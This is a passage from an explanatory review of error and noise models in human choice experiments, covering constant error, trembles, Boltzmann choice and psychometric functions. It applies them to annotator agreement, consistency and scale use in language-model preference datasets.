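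They also found that the better-fitting error model differs from person to person. For some people, nearly all the constant-error combinations ranked above the white-noise ones, and for others it was the reverse. In a statistical test on the combined answers, 53 of the 80 people leaned clearly one way, 32 towards white noise and 21 towards constant error. The test treats the nine theories as independent, but they all describe the same answers and several are closely related, so the number of clear cases is probably too high. Still, Carbone and Hey's warning against looking for one error model that suits everybody seems sound.

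### A check with plainly better options

An experiment analysed by Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden (2002) allows a sharper test because some of its questions had a dominant option, one that was plainly better than the other. Ninety-two people answered 45 questions twice. They changed their answer 18.3% of the time on the ordinary questions. On the questions with a dominant option, they chose the worse one in only 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4%.

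Constant error can't account for both figures. If errors are independent, the earlier formula for repeated questions gives C = 0.898 for 81.7% agreement, which is an error rate of 10.2%. That rate would produce about 94 bad choices on the dominance questions, with a standard deviation of 9, but there were only 13. Those 13 choices imply an error rate of 1.4%, and at that rate people would change only 2.8% of their answers to the ordinary questions, compared with the 18.3% they did change.

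The calculation assumes independent errors and the same C for everyone, but the conclusion holds without either assumption. A person with a settled preference changes their answer only when exactly one of the two answers is a mistake, so if answers changed 18.3% of the time, at least 9.15% of answers were mistakes. If each person erred equally often on both kinds of question, there would still be at least 84 bad choices.

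The argument depends on people having fixed, strict preferences. Someone who is indifferent between the options, or whose taste for risk varies, can change their answer without making a mistake. So the figures rule out constant error combined with fixed, strict preferences, but they don't show whether people changed their answers because they misjudged values or because their tastes varied.

Loomes and his co-authors got the best fit by combining random preferences with a tremble. In their model, varying tastes explain why people change their minds about ordinary gambles, and trembles explain why people occasionally choose a dominated gamble. People did so in 13 of 920 choices, an error rate of about 1.4%. This suggests a tremble rate of about 2.8%, because someone who trembles picks at random and still chooses the better gamble half the time. Trembles became rarer as people gained experience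 with the task.

Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) point out in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* that white noise on its own predicts far more choices of dominated options than experiments usually find. They also call constant error inadequate in most circumstances. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) tested six restrictions on choice probabilities in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, and the data supported only two of them. Loomes and his co-authors cite that experiment as a rejection of constant error on its own.

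Two things help reconcile these rejections with Carbone and Hey's results. First, constant error fails most visibly on obvious questions, and Hey and Orme's questions always offered a safer gamble and a riskier one, with neither dominated. A model that overstates errors on obvious questions would fit such choices only slightly worse. Second, Carbone and Hey compared constant error with only one kind of value-dependent error, in which the noise is equally large on every question, and later experiments suggest that other kinds fit better.

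### Noise that depends on what people compare

Butler and colleagues tested whether each gamble carries its own fixed amount of noise. For each of two bets, they had 138 students choose between the bet and a series of increasingly attractive alternatives, and asked each question at least three times. One bet offered a 25% chance of £40. The other offered a 90% chance of £10 to some students and a 65% chance to the rest. People stop choosing the bet as the alternative improves, and a more abrupt switch indicates less noise.

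People's choices were less noisy for the £10 bet than for the £40 bet when the alternatives were certain sums of £4 to £10, but the reverse was true when the alternatives were long shots at £60. No fixed amount of noise for each bet can produce both results, but random preferences can, because a person's varying taste for risk affects a choice less when the two options are similarly risky.

Wilcox's proposal in *Stochastically more risk averse* is to measure the gap against the range of outcomes in view:

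P(better option) = σ(β × value gap / range)

The range is the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes of the two gambles. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, a £2 gap between gambles with prizes from £0 to £40 is as hard to see as a 50p gap between gambles with prizes from £0 to £10. Wilcox found that, on Hey and Orme's data, this model explained people's choices at least as well as fixed-size noise or random preferences, and predicted new ones especially well. But it could not reproduce the pattern that Butler and colleagues found, so economists have no agreed replacement for simple white noise.

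Dominance doesn't guarantee accuracy either if it is hard to see. *Risky decision making* reports that many undergraduates prefer the second of these gambles:

| Gamble | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 |
| C | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12 |

A dominates C because, for any sum of money, A is at least as likely as C to pay that much or more. People chose C much less often as the experiment went on. In another set of tests, *Dominance and transitivity* found that people chose the dominated option in 4% to 18% of cases, even though the dominance was easy to see. Almost all of these people systematically preferred gambles with a narrow range of outcomes. When the dominated gamble was the "safe" one, they chose it 28% to 45% of the time, after a correction for random error. Those choices seem to follow a rule of thumb, which neither a tremble nor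 white noise describes.

Whether a choice pattern counts as a bias can depend on the noise model. In the common-ratio effect, people tend to prefer $3 for certain to an 80% chance of $4, but prefer a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, this divides the difference in value between the options by four but doesn't change which option is better, so a change of preference looks irrational.

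Some of the shift may be noise. If βg is 2 in favour of the $3, a Boltzmann chooser takes it 88% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four reduces βg to 0.5, and the same person, with the same preferences, takes the $3 only 62% of the time. Constant error would produce no shift, and neither would random preferences with expected utility, so an economist who assumes either would read the drop of 26 percentage points as a bias. However, noise alone can't make one person who prefers the $3 choose it less than half the time.

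McGranaghan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that noise distorts the usual tests of the effect, and they found no systematic evidence for it when people stated how much each gamble was worth to them. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) that the valuation tests are biased, and they defend a stricter test based on choices.

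### Choices with a right answer

In most of these experiments, the economist has to infer both the values and the errors from the same choices. Psychologists avoid this by asking about things they can measure. They plot how often people give a certain answer against the size of a physical difference, and call the curve a *psychometric function*. *Dos and don'ts of psychophysical methods for interpretability of psychometric functions* (2019) traces the term to studies from 1908 in which people judged whether one weight was heavier than another.

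In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) turned such a task into an economic choice. Participants saw two lines on a screen, one at a time and for as long as they liked, and chose one. The longer the chosen line, the more they could earn. The lines differed by 1 to 40 pixels, and the analysis covered 14,280 choices by 119 people.

Accuracy rose gradually with the difference in length, which fits a value-dependent model but not a fixed consistency rate. In simulations, Duffy and Smith matched the overall fit using errors with a standard deviation of 7.5 to 9 pixels. If the errors are Gumbel with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, β is about 0.16 per pixel, and the Boltzmann model predicts an accuracy of 54% for a difference of 1 pixel, 83% for 10 pixels and 99.8% for 40 pixels.

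For the same difference in length, people did worse with longer lines. They also favoured the line on the left. Some people strongly preferred one side, and accounting for these individual preferences improved the fit a great deal. In a labeler who compares two answers side by side, such a preference is a systematic bias, but randomising the order can make it average out.

Duffy and Smith also compared the softmax with Thurstone's bell curve. The softmax fitted better in 17 of 18 versions of the analysis, and the method identified the right distribution in at least 92% of their simulations. This evidence is limited because the simulated people were all identical. If people each follow a bell curve but with different amounts of noise, the group makes more large errors than a single bell curve predicts, which favours the softmax. Occasional lapses would have the same effect. When Duffy and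 Smith gave each person their own sensitivity and side preference, the softmax's advantage on their measure of fit fell from 52 points to 6 in the simplest version of the analysis and vanished in another.

They didn't fit a lapse rate. Psychologists who study perception often do, because people sometimes blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key even when the difference is obvious.

### From paid choices to labels

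People make far fewer mistakes when one option is clearly better than when the options are close, but they still make a few. Both findings should apply to labelers, because they concern how people compare things rather than what they want. Value-dependent error with a small lapse rate captures both. Labelers can also have random preferences. For example, a labeler who cares more about brevity in the morning and more about detail in the afternoon will reverse some judgements without misreading anything, but will always prefer an answer that is both shorter and more detailed.

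Because error depends on what people compare, using one β for every pair is risky. Labelers may find it easy to rank two answers that are identical except for one wrong date, even if the date hardly matters. They may find it hard to choose between a friendly, vague answer and a curt, precise one, even though the choice matters a great deal.

The error rates in these experiments don't transfer to labelers. People choosing gambles or lines earn money from the option they pick, and only they can say which gambles they prefer. Labelers judge an agent's behaviour by someone else's goal, which they may misunderstand, and their pay rarely depends on each answer. The tremble rate of about 2.8% in the 2002 experiment is well below the lapse rates of 7% and 17% that would explain the errors of Loftin and colleagues' dog trainers.

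Paying labelers more may not close that gap. Duffy and Smith doubled the payments on half of the trials, and people looked at the lines more often and took longer to decide, but were no more accurate. Both rates of pay rewarded accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when pay doesn't depend on the answer. Practice doesn't always help. Trembles declined with experience in the gambling experiment, but accuracy with the lines fell by about 4 percentage points over 120 choices, perhaps because people got tired or bored.

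Estimating a separate noise model for each labeler also takes many answers. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people whose preferences and noise never changed, fitted the correct model to 100 choices from each, and used it to predict their choices between new gambles. The true choice probabilities could explain 60% to 70% of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer gamble, but the fitted models explained barely 10%. The share of safe choices each person had made in the original 100 predicted these differences better than the fitted models did. With a hundred answers from each labeler, a simple score on questions with known answers may likewise be more useful than an individually fitted β.

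## What preference datasets for language models show

Preference datasets for language models rarely let researchers check a noise model on questions with a known answer, as economists can when they ask people to choose between a long line and a short one. A typical entry contains a prompt, two responses and one person's choice, and nobody knows how much better one response is than the other. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as a quantity that researchers don't observe but infer from the comparisons.

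Using a reward model's score gap in place of the true difference in quality between two responses is circular, because the model learned its scores from human labels. Testing on labels held back from training doesn't fully solve this. Suppose every labeler has a consistency rate C of 0.8 on every pair, and three people have judged each pair. If all three agree, a fourth person will side with them 79% of the time. If they split two to one, a fourth will side with the majority only 68% of the time. A narrow majority is more likely to be wrong, so labelers would seem more accurate on pairs with larger gaps even though they err equally often on every pair.

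Preference datasets can still show how often people agree with one another, how often they repeat their own answers, and which pairs divide them.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) had seven people compare videos from six video generators. For each pair of videos made from the same prompt, a person had to choose one and say whether it was slightly, clearly or much better. The seven people made 2,696 judgments on 750 pairs. On average, two people chose the same video 66.9% of the time.

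If all disagreement came from independent errors at a fixed rate, the earlier formula for repeated questions would also apply to two equally reliable people. It gives

C = (1 + √(2 × 0.669 − 1))/2 = 0.79

One of the seven, a co-author of the paper, judged all 750 pairs twice and chose the same video both times in 673 (89.7%). The same formula gives a C of about 0.95.

The Boltzmann model doesn't explain the difference any better, because people with the same values and β should agree with one another as often as they agree with themselves.

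Stable differences in preference would explain why people agreed with each other less often than the co-author agreed with their own earlier answers. If each person has a settled preference on every pair and repeats their answers as reliably as the co-author did, 66.9% agreement between people means that two people's settled preferences differ on about 29% of pairs. Collecting more labels from the same people would not remove those differences.

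However, the second figure comes from one person, who may have been unusually careful or remembered some of the videos. If everyone repeated their own answers only 68% of the time, random error could account for nearly all the disagreement, and settled preferences would need to differ on just 3% of pairs to explain the rest.

A consistency rate of 68% is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. Participants could also call the answers about the same, so some of the other 24 cases may be ties rather than reversals.

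Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In *TaP* (2025), annotators who compared answers from two language models agreed nearly 80% of the time, even though they could also declare a tie. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that agreement between experts rose substantially when the comparison included only three systems of clearly different quality instead of six, several of which were similar. A value of C calculated from an agreement rate therefore describes the labelers on one set of pairs and may not apply to another.

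### Does disagreement gather at near-ties?

A value-dependent model predicts the result with three distinct systems, but a fixed consistency rate doesn't. This evidence is also less circular than evidence based on a reward model's score gap, because a system's overall performance depends little on any single judgment. But people may agree less on close pairs either because each person's choice becomes more random or because they have settled, differing tastes that matter only when neither answer is clearly better. Only the first is an error of the kind the Boltzmann model describes.

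Asking people the same questions again can help separate these explanations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did a retest and grouped the comparisons by how strong a preference people had first stated.

| First answer | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |

If we treat every change as a random reversal, the Boltzmann model gives a βg of about 0.9 for the first row and 1.7 for the second. People changed their stronger preferences less often, which fits value-dependent error, but the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, even before accounting for there being only ten participants. More surprisingly, people failed to repeat a quarter of their "much better" judgments. Either these preferences were weaker than people said, or something other than the size of the gap made them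 change their minds.

A much larger test gives a cleaner-looking but uninformative result. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. They hid one annotator's judgment at a time, kept the cases where the others agreed on which answer was better, and checked whether the hidden annotator agreed too.

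| Average strength stated by the other annotators | Hidden judgments | Hidden annotator agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

Real people don't agree on nearly 4,000 judgments without exception. The agreement comes from how Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prepared the data in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to one another and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than 2.

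Two remaining annotators can therefore favour different answers only if one said −1 and the other 1. If the hidden annotator said −1 and disagreed with the other two, both of them must have said 1, because a 2 would have been too far from −1. Every disagreement left after the filter therefore falls in the table's first row, and the other rows would show 100% even if labelers erred at the same rate on every pair. The filter also helps explain the dataset's high agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Wang and colleagues list it among the reasons.

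*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used reading behaviour instead of stated preference strength. Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, which the paper interprets as indecision, disagreed with others significantly more often. Annotators who reread the text agreed more often. The first result suggests that disagreement is concentrated on pairs that people find hard, though a pair can be hard because its answers are good in different ways rather than nearly equal in value.

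The reasons annotators disagree also suggest that not all disagreement is random error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets. Annotators differed over the length and organisation of answers, matters of taste, and whether a model should have refused a request. These differences would persist if the same people answered again, since someone who likes short answers will keep preferring them.

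### When the same person gives different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether labels always reflect a preference. They draw on survey research in which people asked about the same political issues months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored language models' answers on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

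In the first analysis, a pair of similar items counted as inconsistent if the same person had scored them at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because an appendix reports a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a far larger set of pairs. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer, so in the rest a person may have liked one answer better than the other.

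In the 44 clearest cases, someone scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt differently on separate occasions. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as cases where the person had no preference, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as failures to read or understand the task, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications depend largely on the researchers' view of whether anyone could care about the content. The 10 for a friendly greeting, for example, could equally be a slip. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so they can't say how common each kind is.

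In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one version and 0 in the other. The first version's average score was 15 points higher, so some of the difference was systematic and averaging over more people would not remove it.

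### Are inconsistent labelers more permissive?

For their most striking results, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme does not help predict how the person will score it. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, and they say standard noise models are poorly suited to this pattern.

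PluriHarms also reports that filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulations, panels of five drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts. Panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The dataset has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, 28 in total. If so, filtering out the less consistent half changes 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

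The ratio may not measure inconsistency either. Suppose one person scores every prompt about child safety 90 and every prompt about privacy 40, while another scores mild prompts 20 and severe ones 90, whatever the theme. The first person's ratio is 0 and the second's is near 1, but the second is perfectly consistent and pays more attention to what each prompt asks for. People who judge by severity would also give lower scores to the mild prompts in an alarming theme, which would make them look permissive.

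Random answers could also produce some of the shift. If a prompt deserves a 90 and a labeler picks a random point on the scale 30% of the time, their average score is 78. On a scale with limits, such lapses pull high average scores down and low ones up. Comparing the more and less consistent halves of the annotators on harmless prompts would help test this explanation, because lapses should make the less consistent half score those prompts higher.

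The changed verdicts show that the choice of labelers matters when panels are small, but not which verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### One number per person

Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to predict who would be inconsistent, but age, education, income, politics, psychological measures and several other characteristics explained almost nothing. They conclude that inconsistency depends on the combination of person and topic, rather than being a stable, predictable trait.

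Their statistical model divides the remaining variation in the ratio into three parts: 0.008 from differences between annotators, 0.036 from differences between themes, and 0.026 from everything else. Themes therefore account for about four and a half times as much variation as annotators. If accuracy varies in a similar way, a single C or β per person would miss most of the variation and give many labels the wrong weight, as it did for the earlier labeler whose accuracy differed between easy and hard states.

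Annotators differed slightly in their average ratio, so the conclusion that inconsistency isn't a stable trait is too strong. Each annotator contributed about 23 themes, and averaging over that many reduces the unexplained variance from 0.026 to about 0.001, well below the variance of 0.008 between people. The researchers' questionnaire couldn't predict these differences, so a designer who wants to know how reliable a labeler is has to test that person, preferably on each kind of question. Nobody has measured whether the differences last from one month to the next.

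### Weak preferences and missing ones

Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "quantifiable weak preference" for that of a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. A softmax can represent this preference with βg = ln 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues contrast it with a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose, and with answers that depend on the wording or order of the options.

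The same vote share can come from very different people. In each row of the table, A receives 75% of the votes.

| Who is answering | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Half always choose A, half toss a coin | 62.5% | 75% |
| Three quarters always choose A, one quarter always choose B | 62.5% | 100% |

A Bradley–Terry model fits a βg of 1.1 in all three rows, but this is a fair description only of the people in the first. In the second row, the people with an opinion strongly prefer A, and the gap looks small because the others answer by coin toss. In the third, everyone is sure of their answer, but a single reward can't represent both groups' preferences. No method could tell the rows apart from one answer per person.

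Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model could account for all of this. They accept that such models exist but reply that the cases need different treatment, for example discarding non-attitudes while keeping weak preferences. The objection has some merit, since the lapse formula already distinguishes random answers from close calls. But the formula assumes the same lapse rate λ for every pair, and people probably have no opinion about greetings far more often than about medical advice. Estimating how λ varies would require repeated questions, which most datasets lack.

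Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats would be enough to identify someone who answers at random, but the estimate for a labeler with a C of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

Asking labelers the same question again may not reveal that they interpret it differently. If one labeler takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may repeat their own answers perfectly.

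### Different uses of the same scale

Annotators don't all mean the same thing by "much better," so stated strength is hard to use as a measure of the value gap. In the video study, one annotator used the label for 5.2% of pairs and another for 62.6%. Wang and colleagues also noticed that annotators hired through one company gave more strong judgments than those hired through another, perhaps because of their training or because their prompts were harder.

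Annotators also differ in how they use rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were more alike when they compared items in pairs than when they rated them.

Differences in raters' average scores can make an agreement figure misleading. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), the correlations between three raters' scores were about 0.17, which suggests weak agreement. But their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and a measure that counts those differences as disagreement gave 0.014, or practically no agreement. The raters also favoured different systems among the eight, which adjusting the scale would not fix.

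Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for scale use by fitting a straight line for each person:

score = slope × reward model's score + offset

Most people supply few scores, so the method moves each person's slope and offset towards the average, and moves them further when that person's data are less informative. On PRISM, this lowered the typical error in predicting a person's new scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. On PluriHarms, the error fell by 9.66%.

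The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%, because adjusting its scores along a rising straight line never changes the order of two answers. Much of the improvement came from learning each person's average score, and that part appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Differences in average score cancel out when the same person rates both answers in a pair. Scale differences are therefore a problem mainly for learners that use ratings or stated strength to judge how much better one answer is than another.

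A labeler who uses the whole scale may be more expressive than others without being more accurate, so a steep slope doesn't necessarily indicate a high β. A test of whether labelers make more errors on near-ties should therefore compare "slightly" and "much" answers from the same person.

### Changes during a session

A labeler's standards may also shift while they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* extends the Bradley–Terry model by letting the reward depend on the labeler's state, such as how strained or attentive they are. The recorded preferences then average over the states that occurred during labeling.

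Suppose rested labelers prefer a frank answer to a reassuring one with a βg of 1, and strained labelers prefer the reassuring one by the same amount. If labelers are strained 30% of the time, the frank answer wins 59% of comparisons, and the fitted βg is 0.37. If they are strained 70% of the time, the reassuring answer wins 59%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make that result more certain.

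The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no measurements yet. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and it may not apply to those who compare ordinary answers. Datasets often include timestamps but rarely record breaks, workload or what a labeler saw earlier. Asking labelers the same questions at the start and end of a session would test the hypothesis directly.

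### Language models as choosers

Language models make inconsistent choices too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. They described the choices with the lapse formula, which mixes coin tosses with Bradley–Terry choices, but also assumed that a language model could switch between several rankings of the options.

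Chawla and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking with independent noise in nearly all cases, even after they controlled for question wording and option order. Their fitted formula still put almost all its weight on one ranking in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task.
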